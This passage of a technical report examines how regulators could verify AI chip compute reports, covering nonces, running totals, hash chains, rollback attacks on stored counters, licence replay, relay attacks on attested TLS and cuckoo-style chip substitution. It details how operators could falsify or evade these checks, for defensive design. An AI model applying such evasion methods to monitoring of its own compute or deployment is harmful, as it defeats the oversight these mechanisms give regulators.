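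A nonce, a number used only once, stops both versions. The verifier sends a new nonce on day 11, but day 10's report contains the old one, and the operator can't replace it without invalidating the signature.

The operator might then simply drop day 11's report. The table shows what the verifier knows after day 12 if everything else arrives:

| | Chip reports daily figures | Chip reports running totals |
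|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Day 11 (dropped) | – | – |
| Day 12 | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Verifier's total after day 12 | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
| True total | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |

With daily figures, the verifier can see that a report is missing but not how much work it covered. With running totals, it can subtract day 10's total from day 12's and learn that the chip did about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations over the two days. It doesn't learn the exact split, but the chip can do at most 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at full load, so it must have done at least 5.2 × 10¹⁹ on each day.

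The difference between daily figures and running totals matters when a regulator adds up reports from many chips. An operator with 10,000 of these chips would do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 15 days, just above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If five days of daily figures went missing and the regulator counted them as zero, the total would be 6.9 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Running totals would correct the error once each chip reported again.

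Running totals also make reordering mostly harmless. If day 12's report arrives before day 11's, the verifier keeps the higher total and uses the late report to work out how much compute the chip used each day. However, a running total recovers nothing if the chip never reports again, and the verifier then has to decide how to interpret the missing reports.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a counter that doesn't need a saved total. The counter restarts from zero, under a new random session number, whenever the chip is powered on. Other chips keep the highest value they have seen for each session, so an old or repeated message has no effect. This works for tracing how much computing went into a model, because all data leaving a chip carries the chip's log. It would not be enough for a regulator that wanted each chip's lifetime total, because an operator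 could switch a chip on, use it, switch it off and never report that session. The chip would at least need to keep a permanent count of its sessions.

### Hash-chained logs

A total can't show when the firmware changed or which other chips were connected, so the verifier needs a log for these details. A hash chain makes it hard to remove entries from the log without detection.

Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so entry 12 contains the hash of entry 11. If the operator edits entry 11, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 12. If the operator deletes entry 11, entry 12 comes right after entry 10, whose hash doesn't match either. The operator can keep the log on its own ordinary disks, because the verifier only needs the latest hash, signed by the chip, to check everything before it.

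A hash chain shows the verifier that entry 11 existed, even if it is missing from the log. Unlike a running total, though, it doesn't let the verifier recover the missing information, because an entry's contents can't be reconstructed from its hash. An operator could also remove the last two entries and present a log that stops at entry 10, with every link intact. To make this detectable, the chip has to sign the latest hash together with a fresh nonce.

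Hash-linked records already work with current hardware. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes benchmark results from Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards in which hashes link every number to the observation and the check behind it. A reader can audit the record offline from a single archive. Like signatures, these links show that nobody changed a measurement afterwards, but not that it was accurate.

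Combining the two methods would be sensible, because a report with the running total, the hash of the previous report and a nonce would be only slightly longer than one with the total alone.

### Keeping the total through a restart

A running total is reliable only if the operator can't change the stored value while the power is off. If the chip saves its total to ordinary flash memory, the operator can copy the flash at the end of day 10, let the chip work through day 11, cut the power and write the old copy back. The chip then restarts with its day 10 total of 6.9 × 10²⁰. At the end of day 12, it signs a total of 7.6 × 10²⁰ instead of 8.3 × 10²⁰. The nonce is fresh and the signature is genuine, but the total omits the work done on day 11.

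This is a rollback attack, which *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) defines as replacing stored data with an older version that is also authentic. Signing or encrypting the saved total doesn't help, because the chip signed or encrypted the old copy too.

A hash chain would sometimes reveal the attack. If the verifier had already received day 11's report, it would notice that day 12's report contained the hash of day 10's. But if the operator had also withheld day 11's report, the chain would look complete.

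The usual defence is a small monotonic counter in protected memory. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains how it works. Whenever the device saves data, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the counter is at 12 and the saved data is marked 11, someone has restored an old copy.

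A power failure can look the same as an attack. If the power fails after the device increases the counter but before it finishes saving, the counter and the saved number disagree just as they would after an attack, and the device can't tell which happened. Among 100,000 chips, this would certainly happen by accident, and a regulator that treated every case as cheating would accuse honest operators. The capacitor that O'Gara and colleagues propose for saving the total during a power failure should make such accidents rarer.

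Frequent updates also wear out the hardware counter. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a system that updates its counter far less often than its data. At startup, PALÆMON checks that its database's version number equals the counter, then increases the counter before accepting any requests. The two numbers match again only after PALÆMON increases the version number too, so an old copy of the database fails the check at the next start. A sudden power cut could presumably make an up-to-date copy fail as well, which is a worse problem for a chip that has to keep running than for a service that an administrator can repair.

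Types of memory differ greatly in speed and endurance. *CRISP* (2024) compares several and finds that the counters in Intel's SGX (a trusted execution environment) and in Trusted Platform Modules (security chips found in many computers) are slow and wear out quickly. It favors the replay-protected area in the eMMC flash standard, which lasts much longer and responds faster. A chip that saved its total every hour for five years would write it about 44,000 times, so the specification should cover memory endurance.

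If software on the host keeps the total, for example in a confidential virtual machine, the cloud operator may move that software to another server, but the hardware counter stays behind. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes carrying the old counter's value along as an offset and adding it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero. If the offset doesn't load correctly, the process stops. A meter inside the AI chip avoids this problem because its total never needs to leave the chip.

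### Licences sent to the chip

An operator may also try to replay messages sent to the chip. In offline licensing, a regulator sends the chip a signed permission to do a certain amount of computing, and the operator might want to use it twice.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, it looks for a licence and checks four things:

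1. The device number matches its own.
2. The licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The allowance is reasonable (for example, not negative).
4. The regulator's signature is valid.

The chip then records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it stops.

The device number prevents an operator from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents it from using a licence repeatedly on the same chip. Once a chip has used licence 12, it rejects licence 12 and everything below it. If licences arrive out of order and the chip uses licence 14 before licence 13, licence 13 becomes unusable. A network attacker could use this to waste an honest operator's licences, though the regulator could issue replacements.

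The second protection depends entirely on the chip's record that it has used licence 12. If the record is in ordinary flash, the operator can copy the memory, use the licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Petrie points out that signing the record wouldn't prevent this, for the same reason that signing doesn't protect a saved total.

Petrie suggests using the chip's fuses, which it can burn but not restore. Chips with firmware rollback protection already need this kind of memory. Without it, an operator could install an old version of the firmware, signed by the manufacturer, that had no licensing. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has such memory, but Petrie could not tell how much of it was free, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one licence every 18 days over a five-year lifetime.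 Larger licences would use fewer fuses, but a stolen chip could then run for longer before it stopped.

Alternatively, the chip can use a nonce of its own. At startup it generates a random number, the operator forwards it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence for that number only. The chip doesn't have to remember past licences, so an attacker has no stored state to roll back. Petrie proposed this in 2024 as a fallback for chips without secure memory, and it became the main design in his later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. In that design, each of the thousands of security blocks on the chip generates its own 128-bit number and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. The paper puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵.

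The random-number design seems stronger, but it has drawbacks. It relies on a random number generator that is difficult to verify. The paper therefore suggests adding some blocks that use counters instead, with about 2,000 one-time-writable bits for daily licences over five years. Writing those bits requires an external high-voltage supply, which an attacker might disable to stop the counter from advancing. The random-number design also requires a new exchange after every restart, so a power cut followed by a network failure would leave the chips unusable. For network failures, the paper proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

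An operator can also save up numbered licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that, before sending more, the regulator demand a signed report that the chip has used its earlier licences. Like any other report, this one would have to be fresh.

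## Tying a report to the encrypted connection that carries it

A regulator can receive a fresh, correctly signed report over a properly encrypted connection and still be connected to the wrong computer. TLS protects the traffic between the two ends, and the report shows that a genuine device signed it, but neither shows that the connection ends inside that device.

Suppose an operator runs its monitoring program in a confidential virtual machine, and a regulator wants a utilisation reading from it every minute. The regulator checks one attestation report from the virtual machine and then accepts whatever arrives over the same connection. If the connection ends at an ordinary server instead, that server can fetch a genuine report from the virtual machine, pass it on, and then send invented readings.

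Tying the report to its connection matters less when the chip itself signs the figures, because an attacker in the middle can't change them. The danger is greatest for readings that nobody signs individually and for secrets that the verifier sends back.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an endpoint-substitution relay. The attacker's machine accepts the client's connection, reads each request and forwards it to the genuine service, so the answers still look right. The paper focuses on leaks of a customer's confidential data. A regulator would worry more that the attacker could change the answers on the way back.

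### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Attested TLS is the general name for designs that link a TLS connection to an attestation report. The link can be made before, during or after the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. In most of this research, the verifier is the client, the computer that opens the connection, and the attested machine is the server it connects to.

A full handshake in TLS 1.3, the current version, goes roughly like this:

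1. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, its "key share", in a message called ClientHello. The message also contains a nonce.
2. The server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ in its ServerHello. Both sides can now compute gˣʸ, and they derive temporary handshake keys from it and from the two messages.
3. The server sends its certificate. It then signs the messages exchanged so far with the certificate's private key, in a message called CertificateVerify.
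4. The server and then the client send a Finished message, which confirms that both have the same keys and saw the same messages.
5. Both sides derive the application keys, which protect the actual data, from gˣʸ and all the messages up to the server's Finished.

An example with small numbers shows how the client and server reach the same secret. Take g = 5 and keep only remainders after division by 23. If x = 4, the client computes 5⁴ = 625 and sends the remainder, 4. If y = 3, the server computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10. The client then computes 10⁴ and the server computes 4³. Both get a remainder of 18, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only the 4 and the 10 that were sent. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to compute the secret from those two values on an ordinary computer.

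The secrets x and y normally last for one connection, while the certificate's private key may last for months. Much of the dispute over attested TLS is about whether a report should depend on those secrets or on that key.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, divide the designs by when the device signs its report.

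In attestation before the handshake, the device makes the report in advance and typically attaches it to its certificate. Alternatively, a certificate authority checks the report before issuing the certificate. Neither method changes TLS, but the report describes the device as it was before the client connected. Sardar (2025) points out that such a report isn't fresh for each session and doesn't cover the integrity of the software while it runs.

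In attestation during the handshake, also called intra-handshake or early attestation, the server makes the report after the ClientHello arrives and sends it at step 3. The report can be fresh without an extra exchange of messages. Sardar promoted this design in 2024 as offering high security with low delay, but he has since become its most persistent critic.

In attestation after the handshake, the two sides open an ordinary TLS connection and then send the report through it. This adds at least one round trip. According to a comparison by Sardar (2026), this approach requires changes only in the layers above TLS, whereas early attestation requires invasive changes to TLS itself.

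### What the report contains about the connection

Reports from processor-based TEEs include a field that software inside the TEE can fill with any data it chooses. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the security firmware on AMD's processors signs this field without interpreting it. The signature therefore shows that software in the TEE supplied the value. Anything else a verifier can conclude depends on the value itself.

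If the field contains the client's nonce, the report is fresh, but it may not have come directly from the machine it describes. An attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine and return that machine's report over the attacker's own connection to the client.

If the field contains the server's public key, the verifier learns that approved software put it there. The server proves that it has the matching private key by signing CertificateVerify. If nobody outside the TEE has that private key, the connection ends in the TEE. The report can't establish this condition, because it doesn't show how the software generated the key or whether a copy exists elsewhere.

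A report is better protected if it includes a value derived from the session's shared secret. An attacker in the middle has two connections, one to the verifier and one to the genuine machine, and each has its own secret. The genuine machine derives the value from its own connection, so it won't match the one the verifier computes. Stealing the certificate's key doesn't help the attacker, because the key doesn't determine the shared secret.

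### Diversion to another genuine server

The first weakness that formal analysis found in early attestation concerned the server's identity. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) reported in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* that version 8 of a proposed internet standard broke TLS's server authentication.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) is the full study and covers both this proposal and Intel's widely used RA-TLS. Both designs send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, and the server signs CertificateVerify with a temporary key named in the report. The client learns what software the server runs but no longer learns whose server it is.

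An attacker can exploit this by diverting the connection to a different server that runs the same approved software. Every check passes because the second server is also genuine. For example, a regulator that asked about a busy training machine could receive readings from an idle one. The obvious fix is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the report to it.

### Seven ways to bind a report, and their failures

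Fixing diversion did not prevent relay, in which an attacker presents the right machine's report on a connection that ends at a different machine. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that the report could contain, using a version of early attestation in which diversion was already fixed.

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. It treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable and searches for any sequence of messages that would violate a stated property. The attacker in such a model controls the network completely. Sardar and colleagues also let the attacker obtain the private key that the server uses to sign CertificateVerify.

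The property they tested is simple to state. Suppose the client accepts a report on a connection with secret a, and the server issued the same report on a connection with secret b. Then a must equal b. They tested it for three secrets, which they call binding levels:

- Level 1 uses gˣʸ itself.
- Level 2 uses the client's handshake secret, which depends on gˣʸ and both Hello messages.
- Level 3 uses the client's application secret, which depends on everything up to the server's Finished message and protects the data.

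Reaching a higher level implies reaching those below it. The table combines the list of designs with the results in the first version of the researchers' internet draft, by Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)*. The "early exporter" is a value computed from the ClientHello.

| Value in the report | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing (earlier specification) | None |
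| Separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter | – | 1 |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems Contrast, an industry proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the proposed standard | 1 |
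| The researchers' own proposal | – | 2 |

All seven designs allowed relay. The researchers propose tying the report to the handshake secret, but they don't consider that sufficient either. When the two sides compute this secret, the server hasn't yet authenticated itself, and the only client-to-server message the secret protects is the client's Finished message.

They say that early attestation alone may be unable to reach level 3 without further assumptions. This seems to be because the application secret depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the report in early attestation. To reach level 3 directly, the report would have to contain a value computed partly from the report itself.

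The model covers full handshakes in which only the server authenticates itself, and the researchers make no claims about other configurations. This matters for monitoring because many data centres allow only outgoing connections. In those data centres, the operator's machine would be the client and the regulator's computer the server, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the model.

### Which key the attacker needs

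An attacker needs only one of three easily confused private keys to relay a report that contains the server's public key.

| Private key | Purpose | In the relay attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Signs the report | Stays secret |
| TLS authentication key | Signs CertificateVerify; its public half is in the report | The attacker must have a copy |
| Key-exchange secret (y) | Produces one connection's encryption keys | Stays secret; the attacker chooses its own |

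An attacker with the TLS authentication key can pick a new key-exchange secret, sign the handshake as if it were the real server, and present a genuine report from the TEE that names the authentication key's public half. The report is valid, but the attacker knows the connection's encryption keys because it chose the secret used to derive them.

The official record of the flaw, CVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), calls the stolen key the "ephemeral TLS private key", which is misleading because y is also ephemeral. CVE lists three ways to extract the key: physical access to the server, attacks on the processor's speculative execution, and side channels (clues such as timing).

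The latest version of the researchers' draft, from September 2026, adds the risk of poor randomness. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. If software generated its TLS key from such numbers, an attacker might guess the key without entering the TEE. They don't say that this has happened in any attested TLS product.

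Designs that put only a nonce in the report are weaker. Because the report doesn't identify a key, an attacker doesn't need to steal one from the TEE. The attacker only has to pass whatever ordinary certificate check the connection uses, and an operator may well already hold that certificate's key.

### From disclosure to a withdrawn standard

The researchers first reported the relay problem to the vendor of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, on 7 October 2025. The vendor acknowledged it on 14 December. The researchers informed the IETF in January 2026, and the vendor announced the flaw on 27 February. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI tools for WhatsApp; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

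CVE published the flaw as CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March, when no patch existed. It affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10 ("high"), which reflects serious consequences but also a complex attack that requires local access. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

The consortium archived its proof of concept on 22 July, and the proposed standard was withdrawn at version 10 on 23 July. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Cocos AI kept early attestation but changed what the report contains. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new design reaches level 2 and fixes the original flaw. Cocos AI published two further advisories in August, both with a score of 9.1.

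By September, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published vulnerability entries against early attestation, with severity scores from 6.3 to 10. There are fewer separate flaws than entries, because the original flaw is listed in Cocos AI's advisory, the CVE record and its European equivalent. The basic finding still looks solid, since ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted the study and some IETF participants reproduced the results with their own models.

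Sardar and colleagues note that 7.5 is higher than the scores of several published attacks on TEE hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison with hardware attacks is less convincing, because an attacker must obtain the server's key before relaying a report that names it, and a hardware attack is one way to obtain that key.

### Whether the attack needs a broken TEE

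Some engineers accept the analysis but dispute how much it matters. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, attributes the vulnerability to particular protocol designs, not to the hardware or to remote attestation itself.

Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that if a report names the server's key, relay can succeed only after a private key has leaked from the TEE, which under the usual assumptions requires a physical attack. Sakurai excludes bugs in the attested program and unknown flaws in the TEE, which would make attestation meaningless anyway. To defend against physical attack, Sakurai proposes a certificate showing that a trusted organisation keeps the machine in a guarded building.

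This defence suits a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, but not a regulator that suspects the operator, because the operator guards the building. In chip monitoring, the operator normally has physical access to the chips.

Practical physical attacks also exist. Sakurai describes two disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets using a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. On Intel's TEEs, the attacker can even extract the attestation key, and an operator with that key could forge reports instead of relaying genuine ones. On processors that keep the attestation key out of main memory, the TLS key may be the easier target, and a stronger binding would be more useful.

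New systems still rely on the server's public key. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service in which a customer and the owner of a private model add-on each check that the report matches the server's TLS key before releasing their secrets. They assume an attacker who controls the host and network and may relay sessions, but they exclude side-channel attacks on the processor. Their design is sound if the key can't leak.

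The critics of the finding are right that a well-built version of this design doesn't fail by itself. But a stolen TLS key remains useful for as long as the server uses it, while a stolen key-exchange secret exposes only one connection. Tying the report to the session therefore limits the damage from a theft, even where it can't prevent one.

### The remaining case for early attestation

Two newer IETF drafts still include attestation during the handshake. One extends the withdrawn proposal. According to Sardar and colleagues, it changes the value in the report and adds attestation after the handshake, so that a client can check the server again later.

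Attesting early is still attractive mainly because it saves a round trip, which matters to a service that opens many short connections. Sardar and colleagues reply that the new value is still not derived from a shared secret, so relay remains possible. The added attestation after the handshake may prevent relay, but then the early attestation only makes the protocol more complicated. They ask what security property the combination provides that attestation after the handshake doesn't provide alone.

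Early attestation has little benefit for compute reports, because a round trip between continents takes a fraction of a second and a regulator collecting daily or weekly totals can easily wait that long.

### Attestation after the handshake

Exported authenticators are a TLS mechanism that lets either end prove an additional identity once a connection is open. An IETF draft would extend them to attestation reports. In outline, the verifier and the machine first complete an ordinary handshake, including the certificate check. The verifier then sends a fresh nonce through the connection. Both ends derive a value from the connection's secrets using a standard TLS function called an exporter. The software in the TEE includes this value in its report, and the verifier checks that it matches the value it derived itself.

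An attacker in the middle would again have two connections with different exporter values. The genuine machine would report the value from its connection with the attacker, and the verifier would reject it. The report can also depend on the complete handshake, because the device signs after the handshake ends.

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list in April 2026, Sardar wrote that early attestation is open to relay because it lacks this exporter link. He and his colleagues believe that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3 on its own, but this belief is weaker evidence than their machine-checked results against the seven early designs.

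The same connection can carry further reports, which is useful for monitoring. A regulator could keep one connection open for a week and request a new report every hour. With early attestation alone, it would have to reconnect for each report. However, the application must hold back anything sensitive until the first report passes, because the TLS connection is ready for use before then.

### TLSLatch and the server's key share

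Exported authenticators require changes to the application, and many operators would rather not modify working software. Gu, Chen and colleagues designed TLSLatch to add attestation without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

A small program inside the confidential virtual machine monitors outgoing traffic. When a ServerHello leaves, the program records the key share gʸ and checks which local connection sent it. It then requests a report containing a hash of the share, the type of key exchange and a label for the server's role. On the client's computer, another program lets the ClientHello through but holds back everything after it. This program computes the same hash from the ServerHello it received, and releases the held messages only if the report is valid and the hashes match.

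The key share is public, so an attacker can copy the genuine machine's share and send it to the client, but can't compute the encryption keys without the secret y. If the attacker sends its own share instead, the hash in the report won't match. Both attacks fail even if the attacker has stolen the certificate key.

This reasoning seems to conflict with the claim by Sardar and colleagues that the report must include something derived from a shared secret. The difference may arise because Gu, Chen and colleagues assume that the monitoring program endorses only shares generated inside the TEE and that y never leaves the TEE. They support the design with a written proof and don't report a ProVerif analysis. The proof excludes resumed sessions, in which two computers reuse secrets from an earlier connection.

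They tested TLSLatch with a server in a TEE made by the Chinese processor company Hygon:

| Client | Time for a 1-kilobyte request (milliseconds) | Extra time for a 64-megabyte transfer, compared with ordinary TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 | 0.4% |

For the small request, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to ordinary TLS. Producing the report took most of that time, averaging 3.4 milliseconds. The added time hardly grows with the amount of data, because both programs leave the traffic alone once the check has passed.

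Many simultaneous connections are a bigger problem. With 64 requests in progress at once, the server completed about 271 a second, compared with roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS. A batch mode recovers most of the speed by covering many connections with one report, but data can be sent before confirmation arrives, and the earliest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average. A regulator wouldn't need this mode, because even a single server handling 271 connections a second could receive reports from 100,000 chips in about six minutes.

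TLSLatch can also attest both ends of the connection, which would suit a data centre that only allows outgoing connections. Attesting both ends added 2.78 milliseconds to a small request in the Linux test.

### From processors to a GPU behind a host

These results all concern TEEs in a server's main processor. Sardar and colleagues relate their model to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, TLSLatch ran on Hygon's equivalent, and Li and colleagues ran all of their AI computing on an Intel processor, with no GPU. In each case, the TLS connection can end in the same protected environment that requests the report.

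An AI GPU's reports reach the network through the host, where the TLS connection ends. The only part of an H100 report that the requester chooses is the nonce. Host software could set the nonce to a hash of the regulator's random number and the session's exporter value, and the GPU would sign it. The regulator would then know that the GPU had made the report for this connection, but not that the connection ended anywhere near the GPU, because the GPU signs whatever nonce it receives. In a processor-based TEE, by contrast, approved software can take the exporter value from its own connection.

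The relay attack is difficult in other settings because the attacker must first obtain the TLS private key. If the host runs an ordinary operating system, the operator already has that key in its own memory, so no choice of handshake can prevent the attack.

A confidential virtual machine on the host can narrow the gap. The regulator would check the virtual machine's report against the TLS session. The approved software inside the virtual machine would then check the GPU's report and accept readings only over its own encrypted link to that GPU. Because the second check depends on the first, a physical attack on the host's processor would also undermine the GPU readings that the regulator receives.

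If the chip signs its own operation count, TLS mainly keeps the figures confidential. In a later design, the chip's security processor could make its own key share and include it in the signed report. An encrypted channel could then end inside the chip, and the host would only forward data it can't read.

Even a perfect link between report and connection wouldn't stop the operator from answering with a different machine. Gu, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to any environment the verifier accepts doesn't need to copy secrets from the intended one, because it can make its own environment the endpoint of the connection. An operator with thousands of genuine machines has many such environments to choose from, so the regulator also has to establish which machine answered.

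## Tying a report to one physical machine

Suppose a regulator requests the running total of compute use from GPU 17 in an operator's data centre. The operator passes the request to GPU 18, which has been idle all month, and returns that chip's report instead. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid, the firmware is approved and the figures are accurate, but the report describes the wrong chip.

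Checking the device number would catch this swap. It is harder to confirm that the GPU with the right number is in a particular server, that the server is in a particular building, and that nobody has copied the GPU's key.

### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that record which software a computer has started and sign the record. In Parno's example, Alice wants to check a PC before she types in a password, so she connects a small trusted device that requests a signed report from the PC's TPM. Malicious software on the PC forwards the request to a second computer, which the attacker owns and has running only approved software. The second computer's TPM returns a correct report about its own machine, and Alice wrongly trusts the infected PC. Parno named this the cuckoo attack,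 after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

The attack works because a TPM's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Parno modelled the attack in formal logic and derived the contradiction that Alice's PC was both trusted and untrusted. He attributed this to a rule that accepted a computer's own claim about which TPM it contained. The rule could be replaced with a direct hardware connection to the TPM, or with a trusted person's statement about which TPM is in which computer. Most later defences depend on such a statement.

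Parno showed that disconnecting the PC from the network doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who owns a TPM can extract its private key and build it into the malicious software, which can then answer without a network connection. Timing the answer didn't work either, because the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to sign. Light could circle the earth about four times in that period, so relaying the request to a distant TPM could add little delay by comparison.

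Unlike a regulator, Alice can vouch for the physical safety of the PC in front of her, and her attacker is somewhere else. The operator of an AI data centre may own both the machine being examined and the machine that responds, and the regulator may never have seen either.

### What a copied key changes

The attacks disclosed in 2025 showed that physical access can be enough to extract a TEE's attestation key. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks their TEEs are meant to resist, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, so an operator could extract a GPU's attestation keys too.

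Anyone with a copy of a chip's key can sign reports as that chip from anywhere. For example, an operator could move 1,000 registered GPUs to a secret site and leave behind an ordinary server with copies of their keys. The server could sign any nonce, firmware hash or operation count. It could also respond as quickly as the missing GPUs, so a check based on signal delay would not detect the move.

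However, each stolen key works for only one device number. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer's certificates tie an attestation key to the processor it came from. The operator has to extract 1,000 keys if the regulator expects reports from 1,000 specific chips, but one stolen key could be enough if the regulator accepts any genuine chip. A list of expected device numbers therefore helps even though it can't prevent theft, especially if extraction takes skilled work on every chip.

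### Combining a processor's report with a TPM's

A report from a TEE identifies the software in a confidential virtual machine, but not the building it runs in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design that adds this information by combining the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM in the same server. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate.

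The attack to prevent is "mix-and-match", a variation on the cuckoo attack. An operator runs the virtual machine on hardware it can tamper with, and gets the TPM evidence from an honest server in a reputable data centre. The virtual machine's evidence and the TPM evidence are both genuine, but they come from different machines.

In the stricter version of DCEA, the customer rents a whole server and installs its own host software. The process has four steps:

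1. As the server starts, its physical TPM records hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). It also records the hash of a software TPM that serves those virtual machines.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded hashes match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a statement identifying this key.
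3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the software TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both reports, confirms that the key matches the hash, compares the two records of what software started, and traces the physical TPM's certificate to the cloud provider.

If the operator modified the host software to respond on behalf of a different machine, the recorded hashes would change and the signing key would stop working. The provider's certificate and the processor's unique number identify the server. Matching hashes alone don't, because two servers with the same software produce the same hashes.

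Rezabek and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls all the host software can't fake the location, under certain assumptions, mainly that the cloud provider issues honest certificates and doesn't physically attack its own servers. They argue that the provider would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain by cheating.

They estimate a total time of about 0.6 seconds, with 0.3 seconds for the software TPM, 0.05 for the TEE report on Google Cloud and 0.2 for the comparison. The strict version is probably slower, because a hardware TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TEE report on their own server took 1.1. The total would be about 1.9 seconds if the steps ran one after another. Both versions are fast enough for an hourly report. Availability is a bigger limitation, because Google was the only one of the five cloud providers they compared that fully supported both versions.

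DCEA would suit a regulator that is suspicious of an AI developer that rents servers from an independent cloud company. It wouldn't help against a developer that owns the data centre, because the developer would issue the certificates for its own machines.

### Certifying a processor's number

A simpler approach is for someone to sign a certificate for the unique number that already appears in a processor's attestation evidence.

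Intel calls its version Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that the platform with a certain number belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks the attestation evidence as usual, looks for an endorsement with the same number, and adds the owner's name to its result.

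The signer doesn't have to own the machine, so a regulator could sign endorsements for an operator's machines. But the draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software gives each one a default lifetime of five years. A signer can set a shorter lifetime. It can also revoke its signing certificate, but this cancels every endorsement that depends on it.

An operator can also give a machine a new number with a factory reset. Intel recommends this when a machine changes hands, because the old endorsement then no longer applies. In chip monitoring, a reset would let an operator discard a machine's identity. A regulator should therefore reject reports from numbers it hasn't endorsed and ask for an explanation whenever an endorsed number disappears.

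Sakurai's TEE Anchor works in much the same way but covers TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation checks a processor's evidence against the manufacturer's certificates, reads the processor's number from it, and signs a certificate containing that number. The number is a better identifier than the attestation key, because the key changes with security updates. TEE Anchor also has a revocation list, so an organisation can withdraw its endorsement without waiting for the manufacturer.

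In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and 5.5 on SGX. Checking the revocation list added at most one millisecond. The check is far faster than DCEA, mainly because it doesn't need a TPM to sign anything. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

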